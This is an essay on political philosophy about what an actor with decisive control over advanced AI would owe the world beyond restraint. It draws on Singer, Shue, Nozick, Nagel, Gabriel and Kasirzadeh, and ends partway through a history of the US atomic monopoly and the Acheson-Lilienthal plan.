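# Positive duties of actors who gain decisive control over advanced AI

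## What decisive control is, and what a duty beyond restraint would be

An actor has decisive control over advanced AI when it commands systems so far ahead of everyone else's that it could settle major outcomes without other people's consent. The actor might be a company, a state or a coalition of states. Much of the writing on AI governance asks how likely such a position is and how to prevent its abuse, which is a separate question from what the actor would owe to everybody else. Few people would dispute that it would have a duty of restraint, meaning that it must not attack or coerce others, seize power over them, or deploy a system it knows to be dangerous. There is much less agreement on whether it would also owe active help, which could mean repairing harm, removing dangers, sharing access to AI or the money it earns, or keeping other people safe while the technology upsets existing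 arrangements. Philosophers call duties to help positive duties, and most of their arguments about them concern famine, poverty and climate change.

### How far ahead counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the strongest version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological and general superiority great enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the superiority required depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also treats domination as requiring much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant actor may have to be safe from any present or future attack. A state that can destroy its rivals but is still vulnerable to destruction by them would not meet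 that standard.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make permanence part of the definition by describing an actor that can get its way across every lever of power and keep doing so indefinitely. They doubt that anyone could reach this position, because the actor would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could widely subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. If it gained a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance too, and its rivals' fate would depend on its will. Only the monopoly fits Bostrom's definition, but subnuclear dominance would still let a state settle many matters without asking anyone,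 so it raises the question of duties in a milder form.

A lead in AI is much less than decisive control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would gain a decisive military advantage if two conditions held. Its military capability would have to leap suddenly, because rivals can keep pace with gradual improvement, and the leap would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought both likely. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological edge in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought even a lead of months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very fast. *Against racing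 to AGI* (2025) objects that very advanced AI might overwhelm a competitor that has only today's systems but give no such advantage over one that is slightly behind.

A head start can run out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that a temporary lead in speed becomes a permanent advantage. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and in 2024 it drew $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion, but it did not open a durable gap in capability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing belief that, beyond some point, the leader can hold or even widen its lead indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company at the frontier could do this, for example, by buying up rare earths, chip materials and sites for power stations before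 others saw their importance. A temporary advantage is therefore not yet decisive control, though its holder may be able to turn it into decisive control.

Market share is also a poor guide to decisive control, since a firm can sell most of the world's AI and still answer to courts, tax offices and police. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, AI researcher Paul Christiano said he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources and get away with it. The firms are far larger now than in 2014, but his point about force still holds.

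As of December 2026, nobody has decisive control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models and are close together, while the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. The leading companies also hold stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the gaps exactly, and if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive, closeness today is only limited reassurance. The question of what a holder would owe is therefore hypothetical, but partial forms of it have already come up. A company whose unreleased model finds software flaws that others cannot yet find has to decide whose software to repair first, without the consent of the people who depend on that software.

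### Restraint and what lies beyond it

"Restraint" has a narrow sense in the strategic literature. For Patell and Guest, it is a strategy under which the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. They argue that this serves US interests because frightened rivals might otherwise start a preventive war. That reasoning weakens as the US advantage grows. They also point out that consequences serious enough to make a state keep its word today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power. A moral duty of restraint would be wider, since it would also forbid coercion short of destroying a country, and it would still bind a holder of decisive control who had nothing left to fear.

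The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right brings three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have already been deprived. If a woman needs insulin to stay alive, everyone has to leave her supply alone. Somebody, usually the police, has to stop a thief from taking it. If she loses it anyway, somebody, not necessarily the police, has to get her more. Human rights lawyers use nearly the same scheme under other names, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Legal Duties* lists duties to respect, protect and fulfil. Only the first of Shue's duties is restraint. A holder of decisive control could perform it perfectly and still stand by while a third party used stolen AI to attack a hospital system.

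Duties also differ in how much choice they leave. A strict duty, which philosophers call perfect, fixes what the bearer must do and for whom. An imperfect duty sets an end, such as the welfare of others, and leaves the bearer some choice about how much to do and when. A duty to help can be strict, as when a doctor has agreed to see a patient at nine o'clock. Philosophers dispute how much freedom an imperfect duty leaves. In *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, Galvin defends a permissive reading of Kant against a rigorist one, on which a person may not pass up an available act of kindness merely to pursue some non-moral interest. The permissive reading suits an ordinary giver, but it would leave an actor with decisive control free to choose who gets help, and that freedom would be a considerable power in itself.

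Restraint is not always easy, either. Lichtenberg observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* that people used to find it easy to avoid harming others, because harm meant hitting or stealing, but ordinary shopping and travel now contribute to damage far away. A developer whose systems were used throughout hospitals, banks and power grids could not avoid harm just by ceasing to act, since switching the systems off would also hurt people.

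### Five grounds for a duty to help

A positive duty needs a ground, some fact that makes it hold for a particular actor. Five are especially relevant to decisive control.

The first ground for such a duty is the capacity to help. Peter Singer's 1971 paper *Famine, Affluence and Morality* gives the standard case. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning, and he ought to wade in even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer used the case to apply his principle that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version says they must prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. On either version, it makes no difference how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer applied the principle to governments as well as individuals. Britain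 had by then given £14.75 million for nine million refugees from East Bengal, while its share of the irrecoverable costs of the Concorde airliner had already passed £275 million. He concluded that such giving is a duty. If capacity grounds duties at all, decisive control would ground very large ones, subject to objections about how much a duty can demand and about ownership.

Contribution to the danger is a second ground. In Lichtenberg's variation on the pond case, a bystander who pushed the child in, even by accident, has a reason to rescue her beyond the one everyone has. The political philosopher David Miller finds the same idea in the principle that polluters should pay, which he examines in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008). Responsibility is harder to settle when the contributor did not know of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* reports the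 objection that countries could not be responsible for emissions before 1990, when few people knew that emissions did harm, and the reply that one can be liable for harm without being to blame for it. Much the same dispute would arise over a developer whose model turned out to have an unforeseen dangerous ability.

An actor may instead have benefited from other people's work. AI developers train their models on text, pictures and code that others made, mostly without paying them. The corresponding rule in climate ethics is that those who gained from emissions should bear more of the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' objection that people often cannot control whether they benefit.

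A promise can bind an actor who caused no harm and gained nothing. Its wording largely determines who has a claim and how much they can claim, so a clearly worded promise is the most precise of the grounds for a duty, but a vague one is of little use.

Lastly, an actor may have a positive duty because it controls other people's lives. A prison has to feed its inmates, regardless of who caused their hunger, because it has taken away their means of feeding themselves. This ground for a duty applies to decisive control almost by definition, although how much of other people's lives the holder would control depends on how it used its position.

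Miller asks how to identify the actor who must put a bad situation right, a duty he calls remedial responsibility. In his 2008 lectures, he warns that if a duty falls on "human beings collectively", each person can pass it on to someone else. He looks instead for connections between a possible helper and those who need help, and lists six: being to blame for their condition, being answerable for it without blame, having merely caused it, having benefited from it, being able to relieve it, and sharing a community with them. The list does not include promises or control, so it does not cover everything that might bind a holder of powerful AI.

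The connections may point to different people. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, imagines a team of mountaineers, one of whom is injured and has to get down the mountain. If the injury is serious, perhaps the strongest climber should go with him, in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend may be the right companion, and if a teammate caused the injury, she may owe him the help as compensation. When the teammate who caused it is also his sister and an excellent climber, all these reasons favour her. Collins also suggests that a heavy burden may weaken a duty based on capacity more than one based on blame. With AI, the company best able to remove a danger may not be the one that created it, and a third may have promised to deal with it. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, criticises Miller over such divisions, objecting that his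 theory could leave states that caused suffering with no duty to relieve it. One possible answer is to let the capable actor help at once and recover the cost later from whoever did the damage.

To test a supposed duty, we need to know what triggers it, who can claim it, what it requires, and when it ends. In the pond case, the duty is triggered by a child in trouble within reach, and she is the one who can claim it. The rescuer has to pull her out but need not pay for her schooling, and the duty ends when she is on the bank or when going further would drown them both. With decisive control, each question is harder to answer, and the answer depends on what gives rise to the duty. A duty to repair damage ends, in principle, when the damage is repaired, and a duty to keep a promise ends when the promise is kept. A duty that comes from controlling people's lives lasts until they have their independence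 back. A duty based on the capacity to help has no such natural end, because a very powerful actor would keep finding people it could help.

### The view that restraint is enough

The simplest opposing view is that the holder owes the world only restraint. Lichtenberg describes the general outlook, that morality requires only minding one's own business, and connects it with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a state may forbid people to harm others but may not force them to help. On this view, a company that built its AI systems honestly and threatens nobody may choose whether to share them. Generosity would be admirable, but nobody could demand it. The view also reflects a political worry that an actor with overwhelming power and a duty to improve other people's lives would always have an excuse to control those lives, and that people can be dominated even by a ruler who treats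 them well.

The worry about excuses is serious, but it counts more against some kinds of help than others. Publishing a fix for a software flaw gives the publisher much less power over people than policing their computers would. The moral claim is harder to defend. Lichtenberg grants that having caused harm always adds a reason to help, but she notes that this does not show the other reasons to be weak, and few people would excuse the man who walks past the pond. Nozick himself accepted that people must keep their agreements and make good the wrongs they do, so promises and contribution to harm can still create duties on his view, at least where the contribution was wrongful. Even on that view, a developer would owe much more than restraint if it had made a binding promise to share the gains and then reached decisive control by recklessly building the systems that now endanger everyone else.

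## The argument that everyone is owed a share of the benefits

The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. They hid the forceps in their bags and used them under drapes so that no competitor could copy them. Other doctors who faced an obstructed birth could try a caesarean section, which was often fatal, or break the mother's pubic bone. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own invention, and within a decade forceps had become standard practice.

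Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, contrast this story with the history of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed in 1959. The belt halved the rate of injury in car accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Volvo filed an open patent, which let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties, and the belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. If people owe each other only restraint, then Volvo was simply generous and the Chamberlens did nothing wrong, since they attacked nobody and took nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a technology is important enough, other people have a claim to benefit from it.

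The seat belt is an easy case, though. Volvo gave up some royalties, other manufacturers paid for their own belts, and the design was of no use as a weapon. Sharing advanced AI might require a constant supply of computing power and might give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a technology's harmful uses may justify limits on sharing knowledge. They suggest that its makers can then deliver the benefit through safe tools and services.

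### The Central Claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim is that, for advanced technologies, "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use", including people who contributed nothing directly to the invention. A technology counts as "advanced" only if it profoundly affects many parts of life and is likely to create enormous value when people distribute and use it well. Electricity and the steam engine are the models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect advanced AI to qualify, but they accept that the claim might not apply to it directly if it turned out to be less important than they expect.

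A material benefit is more than an opportunity to use AI. A farmer who may legally use an AI crop adviser but has no phone signal gets no benefit from it, and about two billion people still have no internet access. The benefit can reach people directly or through a clinic or a government, and it can also take the form of money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably also have a right to a say in governing the technology and a right to protection against its risks, but they argue only for the Central Claim, which concerns material benefit.

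They leave open how much each person should receive and by what mechanism. Free release, subsidised access or ordinary sales at affordable prices could all satisfy the claim. On the amount, they say only that "something significant" is due to everybody in a world like the present one. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to honour the claim, though the paper states that the views are their own. Their conclusion goes against the narrow interest of an AI developer, but because it specifies no amount, it does not yet commit their employer to much.

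They offer five arguments and do not think any one of them is conclusive. They think the arguments together establish a *pro tanto* case, meaning a real reason to share that stronger reasons could outweigh.

### Human rights

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed it because they thought countries needed access to science to develop economically. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the declaration, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) contains a similar right. Article 27 also protects the moral and material interests of authors and scientists in their own work, so it supports both sides of the dispute.

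Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely less on the wording of Article 27 than on a short list of things that everyone needs for a minimally decent life, such as food, health care, shelter and education. If people cannot get these things without a certain technology, they have a claim to it, and the claim can override the owner's wish to keep exclusive control. The clearest case is a drug that is the only way to prevent great loss of life in an epidemic. They extend the argument to technologies that are merely the best feasible way to meet a need. In poor countries, for example, mobile phones have helped people earn a living and get health information without waiting for foreign aid or better institutions.

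Everyone can make this claim, but only on technologies that serve basic needs, and it lapses when people have what they need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this cap. They also concede that AI is not yet important enough to basic rights for such claims to apply to it widely. But they argue that the content of rights grows with technology. If AI made much better medicine cheap, people could reasonably expect a higher standard of care as a basic right. That is plausible, but it makes the cap much less definite, because people may never reach a minimum that rises with every advance.

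### Beneficence and how much it can cost

An actor who passes up the chance to do an enormous amount of good has wasted something, even if nobody is starving. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first put this in terms of act consequentialism, the theory that people must always do whatever leads to the best overall outcome. On that theory, a developer would be wrong to let a few people capture gains from AI that could have given everyone a high standard of living. Many philosophers reject the theory because it is too demanding, permits sacrificing some people for others, and gives too little weight to rights.

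Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore fall back on a more modest principle, that people ought to do an enormous amount of good when it requires little sacrifice. This resembles the weaker version of Singer's principle, but it also covers doing great good, not just preventing something very bad. It applies to every kind of benefit and has no cap, so it still holds after everyone has enough to live on.

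Advanced AI is very expensive to build, so sharing it may not count as cheap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the size of a cost depends on how much good it would do, and that most development costs are minor compared with the gains to the whole world over many years. But losing a leg to save a thousand lives is a large sacrifice, even though the loss is small relative to the gain. If we always measure sacrifices against the good they do, the modest principle becomes nearly as demanding as the theory it replaced.

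The philosopher Richard Miller (not David Miller, who wrote on remedial responsibility) measures cost in absolute rather than relative terms. As Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report his view, what matters is the absolute cost that a principle of aid would be expected to place on each person, and greater gains to others do not offset it. Suppose that sharing a system would cost its developer $10 billion and bring the world $1 trillion. On the relative measure, the cost hardly counts because it is only 1% of the gain. On Miller's measure, all that matters is how losing $10 billion would affect the people who bore the loss. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that his view deserves more study, but they maintain that morality can sometimes impose substantial costs.

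Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could have made a stronger reply by separating the cost of building a system from what a developer loses by sharing it. A developer with a finished system has already paid for the training. By sharing the system, it gives up computing power, revenue and perhaps part of its lead. Those losses may be much smaller than the cost of development, although a developer that expected them might have invested less. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recognise this incentive problem and think that developers should get a fair return, but they do not say how large that return should be.

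The objection that a duty demands too much is also weaker for a company than for a person. Critics of Singer usually argue that someone who kept giving until it really hurt would have no life of her own, and a company has no such life to lose. Its employees and shareholders do have interests, and some of the shareholders may be pension funds investing for many people with modest savings, but a rule that cut a very large profit to a large one would not deprive any of them of a normal life.

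### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Where output per person is below $1,000 a year, almost nobody can earn the average income of a rich country, however hard they work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that luckier people have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness. General-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity did much to determine which countries became rich, so whoever controls the next one can do a great deal to make life chances more equal.

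This argument applies no matter who caused the inequality. It covers everyone and every advanced technology, and it would continue to apply after basic needs were met, until people's chances in life no longer depended on where they were born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that the better-off could send money instead of sharing technology. They reply that the better-off do not send nearly enough money, and that access to technology determines which opportunities people have later.

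A deeper objection is that bad luck may be regrettable without giving anyone a duty to correct it. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who each work alone for two years on separate islands. They then make contact by radio and learn that some have far more than others. Even if they could send goods to one another, he thinks, the poorest man would have no claim of justice on the rest, because each is entitled to what he produced by his own efforts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that believers in fairness can keep their view, since most people treat fairness as a weighty reason in ordinary life. This will not persuade anyone who shares Nozick's intuition. But his example depends on the islands having had no contact. If one Crusoe had built his boat from another's timber, the case would look different, and the arguments from shared knowledge and from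 the world economy depend on connections of that kind.

### The tree of knowledge

Every AI developer relies on mathematics, science and engineering that other people worked out over centuries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge, and they draw two arguments from it. The first, which concerns the past, is that science is a shared practice in which people who use the common stock of knowledge should also add to it, a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism. People usually do this by publishing their results. When publishing would be dangerous or insufficient, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the developer can contribute by paying for the health and education of the people who keep the practice going.

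The other argument concerns people who contribute to AI today, including the miners who dig up rare earths, the teachers who train engineers, the taxpayers who fund research and roads, and the people whose writing ends up in training data. Developers pay some of them through wages, taxes and purchases, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the payment is fair or that it reaches everyone. Because this argument is based on reciprocity, it does not limit what people are owed to what they need. But it suggests unequal shares, since people who contributed more could reasonably ask for more.

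Nozick objects to debts of this kind because he thinks other people cannot put you in debt by giving you benefits you never asked for. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to play records, read the news and tell stories on it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick thinks you do not have to give up your day. He compares the scheme to throwing books into people's houses and then demanding money for them. He concludes that modern people have no general debt to society for the language, institutions and ways of doing things that they inherited.

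Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not like the neighbour at the window, because they seek out the benefit by collecting public knowledge on an industrial scale and building commercial products from it. The objection also concerns debts that others may enforce, and a developer might have a moral responsibility to give something back even if nobody could rightly force it to. The point about active use seems the stronger of the two. Nozick would add that contributors who sold their work at a price they accepted have already received their due. That may be true of an engineer or a chip supplier, but it cannot be true of a writer whose text a developer copied without asking, because the writer never sold it to the developer.

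It is harder to show that everyone in the world has contributed to modern AI, since young children and the inhabitants of remote islands may have added nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the old idea that all people own the earth's natural resources in common, which would give everyone a claim on the minerals in computer chips. They also argue that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so it is more practical to share widely. That is a good reason to give everyone a share, but it does not show that every recipient has earned it.

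### The world economy and Nagel's denial

The argument from global economic institutions holds that large systems of cooperation must meet standards of justice if they use force and people cannot avoid them. The usual example is the state, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the world economy now qualifies too, because it involves cooperation on a huge scale, treaties and sanctions back its rules, and it affects everyone's prospects whether they agree to it or not. It also falls far short of any reasonable standard of justice. About 650 million people go hungry. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones, and international practice lets whoever rules a country sell off its natural resources. Technology companies profit from this system and have an unusually powerful means of improving it, so they share the responsibility for doing so. The argument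 covers everyone who lives under the world economy, and it would no longer apply if that economy became just.

In a 2005 article, published in Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Nagel denied that full economic justice extends across borders. He still thinks everyone must respect the basic rights of all human beings, and must rescue people from extreme threats such as starvation if they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own ends. These humanitarian duties depend on how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Justice, as Nagel uses the word, is about how people's positions compare, and he thinks we owe it only to those with whom we share a sovereign state.

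Nagel's reason is that a state imposes laws on its members by force and also makes those laws in their name, asking them to accept its authority even when they disagree. They can therefore demand a justification for any arbitrary inequality that the laws produce. A country's immigration policy may greatly affect foreigners, but the country does not make it in their name or ask them to endorse it, so the country does not owe their interests equal consideration. Trade alone does not change this. In his example, Nagel lives under the same government as the New Yorker who irons his shirts, but he is linked to the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer by bargains between separate states.

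If Nagel is right, the argument from economic institutions fails for the world as it is now, and the argument from the luck of birth is weakened too. He points out that nobody deserves to have been born in a particular country, so arbitrariness alone cannot make an inequality unjust. His view leaves the human rights argument intact, because that argument requires little more than his humanitarian minimum. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him in support of that minimum but do not address his denial of further duties.

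In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla* (2006), Cohen and Charles Sabel argue against Nagel that norms more demanding than humanitarian aid can apply between countries without a world state, although they may be weaker than the norms that apply within a single state. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016) argues that the link Nagel draws between legitimate authority and justice would extend justice to the whole system of states. The European Union is an awkward intermediate case. James Wimberley, commenting on Crooked Timber's *Nagel's Atlas* (2005), objected that Nagel treats it as just another organisation of states and so does not take federalism seriously. Nagel does consider a sliding scale on which people would owe each other more justice as their institutions became more closely connected, but he finds it less plausible than either a single standard for all of humanity or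 a sharp line at the border.

That seems the weakest part of his position, since political authority does come in degrees. He found the choice difficult and admitted that his view is convenient for people in rich countries, most of whom he thought shared it. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), however, describe the view that justice covers all human beings as "the one to beat" among philosophers.

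### When governments fail to act

Most people would expect governments to secure human rights and reduce poverty, and technology companies to pay their taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views on which the governments' duty could still fall on a company. On the view they call institutionalist, each state has the first responsibility for its own people. If it cannot or will not meet that responsibility, the duty passes to richer states and then to whoever has the capacity to help. They call this "waves of duty", a phrase from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. On the view they call interactionist, positive rights create duties for everyone from the start. Those duties are imperfect, so each actor has some freedom in how to perform them, but it should do its fair share and may have to do more when others do nothing, which philosophers call taking up the slack.

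Suppose that a health programme costs $100 million and that ten equally rich governments and companies should each pay $10 million. All but one company refuse. That company's fair share is still $10 million, but if it must also cover the others' shares, it owes $100 million. If the same thing happens with nine more such programmes, it owes $1 billion. It seems that a company could become responsible for every government's failure merely because it was competent where they were not.

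The argument does not have to go that far. A company that helps is not to blame for the failure that made its help necessary. A government that leaves its people without medicine is still in the wrong after someone else supplies it, and in principle it owes the supplier repayment. The company must also have the right kind of capacity. An AI developer might offer good medical advice in a country whose health service has collapsed, but it cannot end that country's civil war. There are still limits on how much the company must sacrifice, and because the duty is imperfect, a company that helps one neglected region has not necessarily wronged another.

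Even so, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give no rule for deciding when a company has done enough to make up for what others fail to do. They list what other actors are doing as one of several things that affect how much a company owes, so it owes more as governments do less. A government that understood this would have a reason to cut its own spending. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also see an advantage in technology's ability to bypass the institutions that delay other kinds of aid. Sometimes it is one, but a parliament that insists on reviewing a foreign company's medical system may be protecting its citizens, and a duty to help people does not entitle the company to ignore that parliament.

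### What the inventor may keep

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject the claim that inventors are entitled to exclusive benefit from their work, though they do not deny that inventors should profit from it. They argue that owning something places a duty on everyone else to leave it alone, and that it is hard to see how one person could create that duty for the whole world just by inventing a thing or fencing it off.

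Nozick's answer adapts a condition from John Locke. People may acquire property as long as this does not leave others worse off than they would have been without it. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because other people can still get the chemicals and are no worse off. On this account, the Chamberlens were likewise entitled to their secret. But if every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the remaining one may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did not cause the shortage.

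An AI developer resembles Nozick's researcher if it bought its chips and electricity on an open market and left plenty for others. It is more like the owner of the water hole if it bought so much of the supply that nobody else can build a comparable system. Nozick would also limit patents, so that inventors could not stop others from using what they discover independently and a patent would last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. A patent on an AI technique that rivals were about to find might last a few months.

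### How decisive control changes the argument

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh address their argument to "technologists", a term that covers anyone with authority over the design, funding or deployment of a technology, from an engineer to a policymaker. They do not separately consider the case of a technologist with decisive control, for whom several of the limits on what an ordinary company owes would be much weaker.

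A holder of decisive control could give away a great deal before the loss seriously harmed it, so even Richard Miller's test, which measures the giver's loss in absolute terms, would allow large demands. But if sharing gave a hostile group the means to attack, the holder and everyone else could suffer. That risk is a reason to share medicines, energy and safe services before the AI systems themselves, but it does not justify sharing nothing.

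The holder would also have nobody of similar ability to share the work with. In the health programme example, the other nine might now be too poor or too weak to pay, rather than merely unwilling. The holder's fair share would then be larger, and paying it would not be taking up slack. If its AI had put millions of people out of work and so reduced governments' tax revenue, part of its apparent generosity would be repairing damage it had caused.

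Even a libertarian could hold that the holder of advanced AI owes others more than restraint. Nozick argues that people who forbid an activity because it might harm them must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, for example, they owe him compensation for losing a normal part of life. A holder that stopped everyone else from building advanced AI because they might cause a disaster would be imposing a similar ban. Under Nozick's principle, it would have to compensate them only for being worse off than in a normal situation, not for the profits they might have made. Whether the principle applies is uncertain, because it mainly concerns activities that nearly everyone engages in. Hardly anyone trains advanced AI models, but training them could also be described as using tools to earn a living, which nearly everyone does. Nozick admits that his principle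 is hard to apply when the answer depends on how the activity is described.

Nagel's view changes the most. In a footnote, Nagel considers people under colonial rule or military occupation, such as the Germans and Japanese after the Second World War, and concludes that their rulers owe them justice. Such a ruler claims political authority and expects people to support its laws, so in some sense it governs in their name. An AI holder that issued rules to the rest of the world and expected obedience would be in the same position, and would owe people equal consideration as well as rescue. If it only kept its technology to itself, as a country closes its border, it would owe them only the humanitarian minimum. The view has the unpleasant implication that a holder that ruled by force alone, and never claimed any right to be obeyed, might owe people less than one that tried to govern legitimately.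 Nagel observes that such regimes usually claim some authority beyond force, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

He ends his article by speculating that global justice will most likely come through unjust global institutions that people can then reform, because historically concentrated power has usually come first and demands for fairness later. Those demands succeeded partly because rulers feared revolution. Nobody could credibly threaten a holder of decisive control with revolution, so this path to justice might not be available.

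For the same reason, the difference between a share of the benefits and a say in decisions matters much more under decisive control. Competitors, courts and legislatures can settle how much an ordinary company that sells AI must pay and in what form. A holder of decisive control could settle those questions alone. It might give up part of its profits, as the proposed Windfall Clause would require, or join a scheme for sharing access between states, but it could later change its mind. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention freedom from domination as a further argument for wide access to technology, but a holder could fully satisfy the Central Claim and still dominate everybody. Billions of people might receive a generous income from it and have no way to object if the payments stopped.

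## The American atomic monopoly and the offer to share it

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one too. American leaders said publicly that this gave them duties to the rest of the world. In October 1945 President Harry Truman called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust", in a speech that Time reported, and hoped that countries would soon cooperate well enough to outlaw atomic weapons for good. The following June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) refers to "heavy obligations upon us" and gives two reasons for them: the United States was able to make the bomb, and it already had the bomb in its armament. The first reason is a form of capacity to help, and the second is close to contribution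 to the danger.

Britain had a more specific claim. It had begun the first concerted bomb programme and then transferred its expertise to the American one, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in secret during the war to full collaboration afterwards. When Britain asked for practical help in April 1946, Truman replied that the agreement covered only basic science, and a law that Congress passed that year would have forbidden anything more. The United States refused Britain the collaboration it had promised while it was preparing to offer the whole world a share in atomic energy.

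The American monopoly fell well short of decisive control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI, puts the American stockpile at only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept an army large enough to overrun much of Europe. American leaders could destroy cities but not dictate a settlement, and they had to weigh any duty they accepted against their fear of losing the next war.

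### International ownership, step by step

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. After the war the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape its thinking. They worked from an existing American commitment, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes as preventing the destructive use of atomic energy and promoting its use for the benefit of society.

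The two aims were hard to combine, because fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs come from mostly the same mines, refineries and reactors. If countries ran these themselves and only promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of every operation. This would take a great many inspectors, who would need to know the science at least as well as the people they were checking. The consultants thought this would fail, so they proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national control.

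A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run all uranium and thorium mining and every plant that could produce material for bombs. A government would break the treaty simply by opening its own uranium mine, so inspectors would not have to guess at its intentions, and other countries would have time to respond. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no government could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

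Countries could keep the activities the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors, radioactive tracers for medicine and science, and some power production. The authority would license these and supply "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs. Denaturing did not work as the consultants believed, and Baruch had doubts about it in 1946. The mistake mattered because the plan relied partly on denaturing to separate safe activities from dangerous ones.

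The handover was to go in stages. Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed the following order:

1. The United States would disclose enough theory for other governments to understand the plan, but almost none of the practical knowledge needed to build a bomb.
2. Governments would negotiate and ratify a charter, which would create the authority.
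3. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. It would also open laboratories.
4. On a timetable still to be negotiated, the United States would give up its production plants, its stocks of material, its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and the bombs themselves.

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because they feared that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. Bush pointed out that giving up the bombs in a single step would leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army. The finished text therefore said that Americans would still be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons if the plan collapsed halfway. It also said that the monopoly could not last, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. This makes the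 sacrifice look smaller, since the United States would be giving up early an advantage it expected to lose anyway.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

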